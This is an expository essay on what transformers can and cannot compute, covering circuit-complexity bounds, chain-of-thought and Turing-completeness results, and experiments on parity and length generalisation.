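A few limits on single passes have been proved without relying on a conjecture. Strobl and colleagues mention the *permanent* of a table of numbers, a sum with one term for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column. Computing it is provably outside TC0, but nobody knows a fast way to do it on ordinary computers either. Kolaitis and Sengupta also report that if the number of bits stays fixed while the input grows, a single pass can compute only problems in AC0. Such a pass provably cannot compute parity on long enough inputs. Real models do use a fixed number of bits, but this limit is also asymptotic.

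Even if TC0 ≠ NC1, the theorem doesn't give a length at which a particular model must lose track of the cups. The method of combining neighbours suggests that this length can be very large. Suppose each position stores the combined effect of the most recent swaps. In each layer, it fetches the combined effect stored just before the swaps it already covers and merges the two, which doubles the number of swaps covered. The merging step has only 120 × 120 = 14,400 cases. Eighteen such layers cover 262,144 swaps, more than fit into a context window of 256,000 tokens. A network with a few dozen layers can therefore have weights that track the cups across that whole window. A later section discusses whether training finds such weights.

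### The father of the father

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proved a bound with explicit numbers, though only for a single attention layer. The bound concerns *function composition*, which means applying one function to the result of another. For example, a prompt might list the fathers of *n* people, then list the fathers of those fathers, and then ask, "Who is the father of the father of John?"

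The proof turns this into a problem about three people. Grace has the first list, Faye has the second, and Xavier has the question. Grace and Faye may each send Xavier a message, but they may not talk to each other. Grace can send the name of John's father, say Henry. Xavier then needs Henry's entry in Faye's list, but Faye does not know which entry he needs, so she has to send enough information for him to recover the entire list. The list has *n* entries, each one of *n* names, so this takes *n* log *n* bits.

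If Faye sends fewer bits, there are fewer possible messages than lists, so two different lists must lead to the same message. These lists give different fathers for at least one man. If that man is John's father, Xavier receives identical messages in both cases and answers wrongly in at least one.

An attention layer is in Xavier's position. At the token "John", each attention head computes a weighted average, which is a sum of weighted vectors divided by a sum of weights. Both sums split into a part from Faye's tokens, a part from Grace's and a part from Xavier's. The weights on Faye's tokens depend only on those tokens and on "John", so Faye could calculate her part without knowing anything about Grace's list. She would send Xavier a vector of *d* numbers and one further number for the sum of weights. With *H* heads and *p* bits per number, that makes *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits. If the layer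 always answered correctly, Xavier could find every answer from this message. The layer must therefore fail on some inputs whenever

*H*(*d* + 1)*p* < *n* log *n*.

Let *R* be the difference between the two sides. For random lists, Peng and colleagues proved that the probability of a wrong answer is at least *R*/(3*n* log *n*). This lower bound is close to zero just past the threshold and never exceeds one third.

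The introduction of the paper describes *d* as the embedding dimension, which usually means the length of the vectors that pass between layers. In the proof, however, *d* is the width of a single head's output, which is much smaller. GPT-3, whose dimensions OpenAI published in 2020, has 96 heads per layer, each 128 numbers wide. At 16 bits per number, the left side is 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits. The right side first exceeds this at about *n* = 14,350. (With GPT-3's full vector length of 12,288 in place of *d*, the threshold would be about 950,000.)

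A prompt with 14,350 people in each list contains 28,700 statements about fathers. GPT-3 could process at most 2,048 tokens, so the bound never applied to any prompt that fit in its window. The smallest version of GPT-2, with 12 heads of width 64, reaches its threshold at about 1,220 people, which is also too many for its window of 1,024 tokens. Current models have windows long enough for such lists. At twice GPT-3's threshold, a single layer of GPT-3's size would get at least 18% of random questions wrong.

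But all current language models have more than one layer, and this argument fails when there is a second layer. The first layer can copy "Henry" to the position of the question, and the second can then look up Henry's entry. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not hold for several layers.

They also remark that the first function hardly matters in the proof, since the proof does not limit the length of Grace's message. The same reasoning applies to a prompt that lists many birthplaces and ends with "where was Einstein born?", if the layer has to produce the answer at the final token. The theorem is about looking up an entry when the position that needs it does not yet hold the right name, so it is less about reasoning than its title suggests. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the argument to single layers of state-space models, an alternative to transformers.

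### What is proved for more layers

For deeper transformers, Peng and colleagues relied on a conjecture about memory, L ≠ NL. A program can compute a forward pass with memory that grows only as the logarithm of the prompt length, because it can recalculate intermediate values instead of storing them. Deciding whether a chain of permitted steps leads from a given start to a given goal probably needs more memory than that. If L ≠ NL, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this problem in one pass for all sizes. Again, the conjecture is unproved and the result is asymptotic.

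Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, then proved a limit for any fixed number of layers without relying on a conjecture. Their task is a chain of *L* lookups, each using the previous result and another piece of the question. The prompt presents the tables in reverse, so the table needed last comes first. In the transformers behind current language models, a position can attend only to earlier positions. The positions that hold the table needed last therefore receive no information about which of its entries the chain will reach.

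For each layer in turn, the proof constructs a large set of versions of the early tables that all send the same information to the later positions. After *L* layers, some of these versions are still indistinguishable at the final position, although they require different answers.

The theorem covers a transformer with *L* layers whenever *Hdp* ≤ *n*^(1/2^(4*L*)), where *n* is now the number of tokens in the prompt. The exponent is 1/16 for one layer, and each additional layer divides it by 16. With GPT-3's figures, *Hdp* is 96 × 128 × 16 = 196,608. A single layer of this size meets the condition only if the prompt has at least about 5 × 10^84 tokens, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Two layers need about 10^1,355 tokens. For all 96 layers of GPT-3, the required number of tokens has about 2 × 10^116 digits.

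The proof starts to work at these numbers, but the true limits may be far lower. For one layer, the simpler argument with Faye and Grace already gives a threshold in the thousands. Still, the theorem alone implies nothing about any prompt that anyone could write.

Chen and colleagues show that a small transformer with *L* + 1 layers can solve the task that is too hard for *L* layers. So for every depth there is a task that is too long for it, but the theorem does not provide a single task that is too hard for every depth. The result is good evidence that depth matters and that extra width is a poor substitute for it.

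### Multiplication and the zebra puzzle

Quanta Magazine linked these proofs to experiments in *Faith and Fate* (2023) by Nouha Dziri and colleagues. It reported that in early 2023, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. Dziri's team also tested GPT-4 on versions of a well-known puzzle in which clues such as "The Englishman lives in the red house" determine who owns the zebra. GPT-4 always succeeded with two houses and two attributes per house, but its accuracy was 10% with four houses and four attributes, and 0% with five of each.

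The article then presents the theorems as an explanation. It concludes that some compositional problems "will always be beyond the ability of transformer-based LLMs" and suggests it may be time to consider other approaches. Some of the researchers encouraged this reading. Chen and colleagues write that their theorem gives "theoretical justification" for the limitations Dziri's team observed, and Peng and colleagues believe their memory-based result "goes a long way towards explaining" them.

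The explanation does not work for multiplication, which is in TC0, as Strobl and colleagues note. A circuit can compute all the single-digit products of the school method at the same time and then add up the rows with majority gates, which also add many numbers at once when a circuit simulates an attention step. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with logarithmic precision can compute everything in TC0 if their vectors may grow as a power of the input length. So for any given length, some transformer can multiply numbers of that length correctly in a single pass.

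Peng and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they treat multiplication as an instance of *circuit evaluation*, where the input describes an arbitrary circuit and the task is to calculate its output. That general problem is probably too hard for a single pass. But multiplication always uses the same kind of circuit, and a special case of a hard problem can be easy. They warn in a footnote that "composition" in the mathematical sense and the "compositionality" that Dziri's team tested differ more than the words suggest.

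The theory fits the zebra puzzle better. With no cap on the number of houses, puzzles of this kind lead to logic problems that are NP-hard in general, so a single pass cannot solve all of them unless TC0 equals NP. This conditional limit does not apply to a puzzle with five houses. If each attribute can be arranged freely, the smallest version has 4 possible solutions, the middle one has 331,776 and the original has about 25 billion. Given that growth, falling scores are unsurprising for any solver that has to search, including a person, but the growth does not show that the transformer reaches a limit between two and five houses.

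Some of the experiments are also outside the theorems' scope. *Faith and Fate* tests some models trained or prompted to write out intermediate steps, and bounds on a single pass cannot explain their failures. The paper's theoretical section instead attributes failures to small errors that accumulate over many steps, like wrong carries in a long addition. Unlike an upper bound, this explanation leaves room for better training to help.

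Quanta reports that Dziri's team fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication problems. The model then did very well on new problems of the kinds it had practised, including three digits times three and two digits times four, but it was right only 2% of the time when multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit one. Those problems have just one more digit in total, and none of the theorems has a threshold near that size. Such dependence on the training data is typical of a learnability problem, in which training finds weights that work for the familiar formats rather than weights that carry out the general method.

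The article does qualify its claims. It notes that the first theorem covers only one layer and that its practical implications were unclear, and it describes how chains of thought help. It also quotes Peng's remark that larger models can solve much harder problems, but that the difficulty returns if the problems grow too. This accurately summarizes the theorems, but it is equally true of every finite computer, so it cannot show that transformers in particular are a dead end.

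Peng and colleagues are more careful in their discussion than in their introduction, and call complexity results of this type "mere warnings". Later overviews are similarly cautious. Lin and Barcelo (2025), in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, name two gaps between theory and practice: many theorems use simplified forms of attention that may not match the attention in real transformers, and they concern what transformers can express, not what they can learn. In 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still described connecting such results with the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge.

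The scores are now mainly of historical interest. Most modern language models generate intermediate reasoning, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note, so a limit on one pass does not limit the models' answers. Less than four years after GPT-4 failed at the zebra puzzle, AI systems produced the proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Aaronson discusses. Such proofs require far longer chains of dependent steps than a puzzle with fifteen sentences.

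## The claim that transformers can solve any problem

In 2024 Denny Zhou, a researcher at Google DeepMind, announced that he and his co-authors had "mathematically proven that transformers can solve any problem", provided the models can generate as many intermediate tokens as they need. The proof is in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024). The limits in the previous section apply to a single forward pass, and a chain of thought adds more passes. The theorem is correct, but "solve" has an unusual meaning in it.

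On Hacker News, the user candiddevmike quoted Zhou's sentence and objected that the same is true of humans, given enough generations to think. The user aurareturn took this as good news, reasoning that if one AI system equaled one very smart person, a million of them could do a century's work on quantum gravity in a year. Aurareturn noted that this forecast assumed transformers can solve every problem humans can. Another user, wizzwizz4, replied that a transformer can represent any algorithm if it is large enough and runs for long enough, but that finding the right algorithm is the hard part.

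In *LLM Reasoning* (2025), the slides for an April 2025 lecture at Stanford, Zhou later wrote that if circuits of size *T* can solve a problem, "constant-size transformers" can solve it by generating a number of tokens proportional to *T*. This wording is narrower and much closer to the theorem, though "constant-size" still overstates the result. Zhou concluded that developers should train models to produce longer output.

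### One gate per token

Li and colleagues proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that circuits with *T*(*n*) gates can solve for inputs of length *n*, using a chain of thought of about *T*(*n*) tokens. The theorem requires that *T* grow no faster than some power of *n*. Every number inside these transformers has a fixed number of bits, but the vectors get longer in proportion to log *n*.

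The proof lists the circuit's inputs and then its gates, ordered so that each gate comes after everything it depends on. The token at each position is the value of that input or gate, 0 or 1. The vector that marks the position also contains the next gate's type and the positions of its inputs. In each forward pass, attention fetches the values at those positions, the small network in the second half of the layer applies the gate, and the result becomes the next token.

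XOR, the function that defeated the order-1 perceptron, makes a small example. It equals (*x* OR *y*) AND NOT (*x* AND *y*), which takes four gates. If both inputs are 1, positions 1 and 2 contain a 1 each, and the model runs four passes:

| Last position so far | Instruction stored there | Values fetched | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | position 1 OR position 2 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | position 1 AND position 2 | 1, 1 | 1 |
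| 4 | NOT position 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | position 3 AND position 5 | 1, 0 | 0 |

The final 0 is the correct answer. For the inputs 1 and 0, the same instructions produce 1, 0, 1 and 1.

Each pass computes only one gate, so it needs the same few layers however deep the circuit is. Once the model has written a value as a token, the next pass can use it from the first layer. A chain of *T* tokens therefore allows *T* consecutive steps. For the five cups, the model can write the current arrangement after each swap, using one token per swap. No single pass can find the final arrangement for lists of every length unless TC0 equals NC1.

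The instructions are part of the weights, so whoever builds this transformer must already have the circuit, and the network only executes it. A longer input needs a different circuit and therefore different weights. Every position also needs its own vector, so the transformer does not have constant size. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows a different program for every input length.

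This freedom makes "solve" a very weak word, because the theorem allows a transformer to have the answer built in. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose we number all programs and use a row of *n* ones to ask whether program *n* stops. Each length then has only one input, and the right answer is a single bit, which a trivial circuit can output. So for each length some transformer "solves" this problem, although no general method exists for finding out which one.

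### How much a longer chain adds

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) avoids built-in answers by comparing transformers with *Turing machines*. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape, one cell at a time. At each step, a fixed table of rules determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which internal state the machine enters. A single Turing machine handles inputs of every length, and Turing machines can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can.

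A transformer can provably imitate *t* steps of a Turing machine with *t* tokens, each of which records one step. To compute the next step, the network needs the symbol last written in the cell under the head, so it has to find the most recent earlier step at which the head was there. The head's location is the sum of its moves, counting +1 for right and −1 for left, but attention computes averages. If the head is at cell 4 after 10 steps and again after 50, the averages are 4/10 and 4/50, which differ even though the cell is the same.

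The network can also compute 1/10 and 1/50. The pairs (4/10, 1/10) and (4/50, 1/50) point in the same direction, so they become identical when the network scales them to a standard length. Real transformers contain a similar scaling step, called layer normalisation. The proof needs a slightly more flexible version that can scale a selected part of a vector.

The power of the transformer then depends on how the chain grows with the input length *n*:

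| Length of the chain | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| Proportional to log *n* | Only problems that a program can solve with memory proportional to log *n* |
| Proportional to *n* | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can, including the five cups |
| Proportional to *n*² | Also whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

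Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic chain helps. Li and colleagues explain why such a chain adds so little. For an input of about 1,000 tokens, a logarithmic chain might have ten tokens. If each is 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains, so a circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one that is consistent with the network's own predictions.

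The last row of the table also implies a limit. An ordinary computer can simulate a chain of *t* tokens in roughly (*n* + *t*)² steps, since each new token attends to all earlier ones. A transformer whose chain length is a power of *n* can therefore solve only problems in P. If P ≠ NP, NP-hard problems need chains that grow faster than any power of *n*. For example, suppose a model searches a list of 60 numbers for a selection that adds up to a given total. Trying every selection, at one token each and 1,000 tokens per second, would take over 30 million years. A well-known shortcut, which splits the list in half, still takes billions of steps.

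Even chains of polynomial length can be too long to run. Merrill and Sabharwal call so many passes through a large model "likely intractable in practice". Merrill also said in *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* (Quanta Magazine, 2024) that a chain of thought might not be the most efficient way to overcome the limits of a single pass.

### Turing-completeness and precision

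An older theorem has led to a similar slogan. *Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021; first version 2019) proved that for every Turing machine there is a transformer that gives the same answers, provided the transformer can run for as many steps as it needs and read its own earlier output. The number of weights does not grow with the length of the input. Since some Turing machines can run any program they receive as input, a single set of weights can in principle run any program given in the prompt.

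The proof makes two assumptions that real models do not meet. The first is that the numbers inside the network are fractions with unlimited precision. The second is that attention is "hard", meaning it puts all its weight on the best-matching position or divides it equally among tied positions. Ordinary attention gives every position some weight. Pérez and colleagues needed hard attention so that the network could retrieve one past position exactly. They state that transformers with fixed precision are not Turing-complete, and that a Turing-complete network may still be unable to learn algorithms in practice.

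The university teaching slides *Transformers and Turing Machines* (Chiang, Rawski and colleagues, 2024) parody how people cite the result. They first state the theorem as "Transformers are Turing-complete!!!", under the heading "too informal", and then add the conditions about attention, position information and intermediate steps.

*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) extends the result to ordinary softmax attention, so assuming hard attention was mainly a convenience. The assumption about precision matters more. Merrill and Sabharwal again assume logarithmic precision so the network can tell all positions apart. Li and colleagues point out that the 16-bit format used in Meta's Llama 2 has no number between 256 and 258. They conclude that the model, whose context window holds 4,096 tokens, cannot spread its attention evenly over 257.

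Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, studied a standard transformer with fixed precision but unlimited room for text. They proved that no single network of this type gets every sum of the form 1 + 1 + … + 1 right, even with a chain of thought. Each number of terms has a different correct answer, but the rounded signals that mark positions eventually repeat, and attention weights too small for the number format become zero.

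With unlimited precision, changing one of a text's *n* tokens alters the final output of an *L*-layer network by at most a constant times (log *n*)^(*L*−1)/*n*, which shrinks towards zero as the text grows. If the right answer depends on that token, the margin between the network's scores for the right answer and a wrong one also shrinks towards zero. Both results are asymptotic, like the limits on single passes.

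### One system or a growing family

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, object to the way researchers describe nearly all of these proofs. A deployed language model has fixed weights, a fixed context window and fixed precision, but in the proofs the window or the precision grows with the problem. They regard each enlargement as a different model, so the theorems describe a family of models, one for each problem size. They compare this with John Savage's 1972 result that if a program solves a problem in time *T*, then for every input length there is a circuit of size proportional to *T*² that solves it. Because the circuit depends on the input length, the result does not make any single circuit universal.

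They reviewed fourteen constructions. All of them let the context window grow, and only two keep the number of bits per token constant. The theorem behind Zhou's statement is not one of the two, because its vectors become longer even though each number in them has a fixed number of bits.

Hessameddin Akhlaghpour's blog post *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* (2023) prompted the paper but takes a different view of what counts as part of the model. Akhlaghpour first wrote that transformers are obviously not Turing-complete, because a limited context window makes them finite-state machines. He later withdrew this argument because the attention formula works for any number of tokens and the architecture sets no maximum. He also regards higher precision as an implementation choice, like buying a computer with more memory. He still considered the published claims misleading, and judged that five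 of the sixteen papers he examined were wrong to call their models Turing-complete.

The disagreement is partly about what "Turing-complete" means. By the strict standard of Cui and colleagues, a laptop with a fixed amount of memory isn't Turing-complete either, and people call it Turing-complete only because they imagine adding storage as needed. But the strict standard is the relevant one for claims about a product, because users can't add bits of precision or lengthen the context window of the model they are using. The result of Qiao and colleagues also means that removing the limit on length would not make a model Turing-complete if its precision stayed fixed.

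Cui and colleagues then analyse what a fixed model can do. Their system has three parts: a transformer, a rule that picks a token from its output, and a *context manager*, the software that selects the transformer's input when the text no longer fits into the window. They find that the context manager affects the system's theoretical power more than the transformer does.

In some context managers, the model writes a short summary when the window is full, and the summary replaces the older text. The coding assistants Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI have commands for this. Everything such a system remembers must fit into the window, so its memory is constant, however long the input. It can therefore solve only problems that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve. It can't check, for texts of every length, whether two texts are identical, whether one is the mirror image of the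 other, or whether a written-out sum of binary numbers is correct.

This limit can matter at realistic lengths. Suppose the window holds 256,000 tokens, and the system reads a random text of 300,000 tokens and then must judge whether a second text is a copy of it. As with Faye's message, there are more such texts than possible contents of the window, so two different texts must leave the system in the same state, and some of its judgments will be wrong. The limit no longer applies if the system can reopen the original file, because it then has memory outside the window.

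Another type of context manager treats the text as a queue. At each step, it gives the transformer the tokens at the front, adds the new token at the back and deletes the first one. The text never grows, but the transformer repeatedly goes through it and rewrites it. The system therefore has memory proportional to the input length, and Cui and colleagues show that it can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with that much tape.

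A window of two tokens is enough for this. Each new token depends on an old token and its neighbour, so information moves one place per round, and after enough rounds any part of the text can affect any other. The usual sliding window of a chat program is much weaker. It shows the model the most recent tokens and permanently discards the rest, so its memory is constant, as with summaries.

Dale Schuurmans and colleagues proved in 2024 that the system becomes Turing-complete if the manager can add two tokens per step, which lets the text grow. Memory outside the context window can have the same effect.

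A system that combines a transformer with a tool that runs programs, such as a Python interpreter, is Turing-complete even if the transformer's weights are random. Turing-completeness requires only that, for each computable function, some system of this kind computes it, and the software around the network can do all the computing. The claim that AI agents are Turing-complete is therefore true of any agent that can run Python, and it is no evidence about the agent's model. Qiao and colleagues proved a more informative version, in which fixed-precision transformers make the decisions and the tools may perform only simple operations.

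### From existence to a trained model

All the positive theorems so far are existence proofs that use hand-chosen weights. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the model must learn its method from short examples and apply it to longer ones. It uses an idealised learner, like the one behind the C-RASP results, that sees every correct chain of thought up to some length. With a fixed vocabulary, the theory guarantees success on longer chains only for tasks in TC0, the class that already limits a single pass, so a chain of thought loses its theoretical advantage under this stricter requirement.

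The main obstacle is finding what the machine last wrote in a given cell, a step that Merrill and Sabharwal solved by construction. Kraus and colleagues restored the guarantee by giving every cell its own name and having the chain record changes instead of values. If a cell starts at 0 and the chain contains two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, the cell must now contain 1, so the network only has to count the changes. This requires a new token for every cell, so the vocabulary grows with the problem.

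For problems outside TC0, their negative result shows that some way of increasing the test length makes the idealised learner fail repeatedly. That increase may be enormous, so the result does not mean that a trained model must fail on somewhat longer chains. Still, it shows that the existence of a general method is not enough reason to expect training to find one. Wei and colleagues had already applied their stricter definition of approximation to transformers that imitate Turing machines, with the same caveat about finding the best-fitting network.

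The chain of thought must also fit in the model's context window. In the construction with one gate per token, a window of 256,000 tokens holds fewer than 256,000 gates. By a rough count, the school method for multiplying two 48-digit numbers takes about 250,000 gates. A sensible chain of thought would use much larger steps, but the limit would still apply.

Researchers have found ways to reduce the window size needed. *PENCIL* (2025), for example, lets the model erase intermediate text that it no longer needs. A computation with *T* steps and *S* units of memory then requires a window proportional to *S* instead of *T*, although the model still generates about *T* tokens. An exhaustive search needs little memory, so the window would no longer be a problem, but the search would still take 30 million years.

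For transformers whose size and precision stay constant, earlier constructions needed a number of tokens at least proportional to *S* for each step of the machine. Li and Wang's *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* reduced this to *S*^*c*, where *c* can be as small as desired with enough layers and attention heads. When *S* is a million cells and *c* = 0.1, that is about 4 tokens per step instead of a million, ignoring constant factors.

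People on both sides of arguments about intelligence still cite Turing-completeness. In a 2026 blog post, the Poggio Lab at MIT responds to the claim that language models merely match patterns by calling the transformer a "fully capable, programmable computer". That is a fair description of the architecture with suitable weights, but it doesn't show which program a model has learned in training. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, is also Turing-complete, but nobody considers it intelligent.

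Logrus Global's *Why no AGI can be built with language models* takes the opposite view. It argues that a Turing machine may run forever but a language model stops with probability one, so a language model is not Turing-complete and cannot be a general-purpose reasoner. The last step is wrong. People also stop eventually, and a system that always stops after a trillion steps could still solve every problem that takes fewer.

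The theorems do refute the common argument that a system that only predicts the next token cannot carry out a calculation with many dependent steps. The transformer that computed XOR only produces the next token, and the same design can evaluate a circuit of any depth. Cui and colleagues' stronger result covers transformers that see only two tokens at a time. Such a transformer is equivalent to a table with one entry for each pair of tokens, which makes it a very simple n-gram model. It cannot add long numbers in ordinary use, but with suitable table entries it can add numbers of any length if the software feeds it the text as a queue.

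## Tests of the theory on trained transformers

Researchers have trained thousands of small transformers on simple tasks to see whether such theorems predict what training produces. The most common test is parity, which asks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Parity is easy for a step-by-step program, and it is in TC0. Yet transformers that must answer in a single pass rarely learn a method that works on strings longer than those in training.

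### The effect of one bit

Flipping any bit changes the parity, so the answer depends on every bit in the string. A transformer combines information from many positions by averaging. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to 1,000 bits. The average is 0.500 if 500 of them are ones, 0.501 if 501 are, and 0.502 if 502 are. The rest of the network must turn these values into "even", "odd" and "even", and reverse its answer a thousand times as the average goes from 0 to 1. With a million bits, neighbouring values are a millionth apart.

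Hahn proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) that the difficulty remains even when the weights are unequal. If all attention scores lie between −*A* and *A*, no position in a text of *n* tokens can receive more than e^(2*A*)/(*n* − 1) of the weight. For *A* = 2 and *n* = 10,000, the maximum is about 0.5%.

Extra layers do not remove this effect either. Flipping a bit may greatly change the vector at that bit's own position, but it changes the vectors at other positions only by a constant divided by *n*. In the next layer, each of those other positions averages one vector that changed a lot, with a weight of about 1/*n*, and many vectors that changed by about 1/*n*, so the result again changes by about 1/*n*. The constant grows with each layer, but it does not grow with the length of the text because the number of layers is fixed.

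The network's outputs for odd and even strings therefore become almost identical as the strings get longer. Hahn concluded that the network's *cross-entropy*, an error measure that penalises unsure predictions as well as wrong ones, approaches the level of guessing. The theorem holds even with unlimited numerical precision, but it assumes that the layers and weights stay the same as the input grows, and that a small change in the input to any operation causes only a proportionally small change in its output.

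Hahn also proved a stronger result for a type of hard attention where each head looks at only one position. Someone who knows the weights can set a small share of the bits so that they attract all the heads. The output then depends on only a limited number of the remaining bits, however long the string is. Flipping one of the ignored bits changes the parity but not the output, so the network gives wrong answers rather than just unsure ones. Real models use soft attention, and Hahn noted that an equally strong result for soft attention, on the task of evaluating logical formulas, would settle a version of the open question about TC0 and NC1.

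Both results are asymptotic. For any maximum input length, some transformer computes parity perfectly, though it may need more layers, more heads or larger weights as the maximum grows. Hahn therefore wrote that the theorems are not necessarily conclusive evidence of practical limits.

### A parity transformer built by hand

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a transformer with two layers and soft attention that gives the right answer for strings of every length. Let *k* be the number of ones. The network works in three steps:

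1. Attention in the first layer averages over all positions. This gives *k*/*n* and also 1/*n*, because a special start token occurs exactly once.
2. The vector at each position *i* contains the number *i*/*n*. The second half of the layer compares it with *k*/*n* and puts a mark of size 1/*n* at position *k* and zero everywhere else.
3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more weight to even positions. The difference between their results is positive if the mark is at an odd position and negative if it is at an even one.

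If the string has five ones, for example, the mark is at position 5 and the network outputs "odd". The network made no mistakes in tests on random strings of up to 1,000 bits.

This does not contradict Hahn's theorem for soft attention, which limits confidence, not accuracy. When *n* is even, the final difference is 2·tanh(*c*)/*n*², where the builder chooses the constant *c*. For *c* = 1 and *n* = 1,000, the network gives the right answer a probability of about 0.5000004. The network therefore chooses correctly every time, but its cross-entropy is almost as bad as for a coin toss.

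Layer normalisation can enlarge the tiny difference and make the network as confident as desired. Hahn's theorem does not rule this out because dividing a vector by its own size is not smooth near zero. In practice, software adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, and the theorem then applies again. Chiang and Cholak concluded that a measure that depends on such details is probably not very useful for judging what a network can express.

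Their position vectors contain *i*/*n* and so depend on the length of the string. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives a three-layer construction that avoids this dependence.

Suitable weights therefore exist, even in a very small network. Chiang and Cholak then trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same position vectors, starting from random weights. None learned parity, and many other settings failed too. To see why, they took their solution and varied the weight that produces *k*/*n*. Its correct value is 1. If it is 1.01 and the string has 100 ones, the mark moves to position 101 and the answer is wrong. As the weight moves away from 1, the error rises and falls so rapidly that training, which follows the local slope, gets little guidance towards the right value.

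### Sensitivity and sharp solutions

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that every transformer that computes parity on long strings is fragile in this way. Their central quantity is *average sensitivity*, the number of single bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings of a given length. For strings of 1,000 bits, it is 1,000 for parity, about 25 for majority (are there more ones than zeros?) and 1 for whether the first bit is a 1.

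The theorem considers what happens when a small random change is added to all the weights, except the position vectors, of a transformer that answers +1 or −1. If the network computes parity, the expected squared change in its output on sufficiently long strings is close to 1. A network that always answered 0 would have a squared error of 1, so the random change removes essentially all of the transformer's ability to compute parity. This happens because the network must enlarge differences of about 1/*n*, and layer normalisation can do this only where the vector it divides is extremely small. A slight change in the weights usually makes that vector larger, so the differences are no longer enlarged.

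If each setting of the weights is a point in a landscape and the error is its height, parity solutions lie at the bottom of very narrow holes. For any small size of change to the weights, there is a string length at which a change of that size ruins the network, but at a fixed length a small enough change may be harmless. The theorem describes the landscape, not the path that training takes through it. It covers transformers in which every position can attend to every other, and Hahn and Rofin left open whether the same holds for language models, where positions attend only to earlier ones.

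They trained transformers to compute parity, majority, the first bit or the average of the bits, at fixed lengths from 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each length. They then measured sharpness, meaning how much small random changes in the weights alter the output. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but for the other three functions it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. Training can find parity when all strings have one short length. In 39 successful runs at 25 bits, sharpness jumped just as the error fell to zero, as expected if the network had entered a narrow minimum of the loss.

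The theory also predicts that transformers have an inductive bias toward less sensitive functions, meaning that they favor such functions when several fit the training data. Hahn and Rofin drew random yes-or-no functions of ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. When the networks labeled the remaining strings, the resulting functions were less sensitive than the true ones.

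Sensitivity explains why a chain of thought should help with parity, which the known upper bounds from circuit theory cannot explain because parity is in TC0. A model that writes the running parity after each bit needs only the previous result and the next bit for each new token, so the sensitivity of every step stays constant. In the experiments, sharpness remained low even at lengths of around 300.

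### Longer strings than in training

A network that has learned the general method for a task should succeed on inputs of lengths it was not trained on. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) used this test on 20,910 networks and 15 tasks. The *Chomsky hierarchy* ranks tasks by the memory a simple machine needs to solve them. *Regular* tasks need only a fixed number of internal states. *Context-free* tasks also need a stack, where only the top item is accessible, and *context-sensitive* tasks need a tape about as long as the input.

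The networks were trained on sequences of length up to 40 and tested on lengths from 41 to 500. The table gives the best accuracy, in percent, over ten random initializations. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, and a Tape-RNN can also write to a tape.

| Task | Level | Guessing | RNN | Tape-RNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Regular | 50 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 |
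| Are the first and last symbols equal? | Regular | 50 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| Reverse a string | Context-free | 50 | 62.0 | 100.0 | 62.3 |
| Add binary numbers | Context-sensitive | 50 | 50.3 | 100.0 | 54.3 |
| Sort symbols | Context-sensitive | 20 | 27.9 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

The hierarchy predicts the results for recurrent networks fairly well. It predicts little about transformers, which failed at parity on the lowest level and succeeded at sorting on a high one. Delétang and colleagues suspected that the position vectors caused such failures, because they take unfamiliar values on longer strings. Cho and colleagues succeeded at addition by using special position labels, which supports this explanation for that task and shows how much a failure can depend on the training set-up. Delétang and colleagues also say they cannot rule out that suitable weights exist where their training found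 none.

A theory designed for transformers does better. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) studied transformers with fixed precision, soft attention and no position vectors, in which each position attends only to earlier ones. They proved that these networks recognise exactly the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise without ever returning to a state it has left. Such a machine can check whether a string begins with a 1, because the first symbol settles the answer. It cannot compute parity, which requires switching back and forth between "even so far" and "odd so far", or check whether the last symbol is a 1, because every new symbol can reverse the answer.

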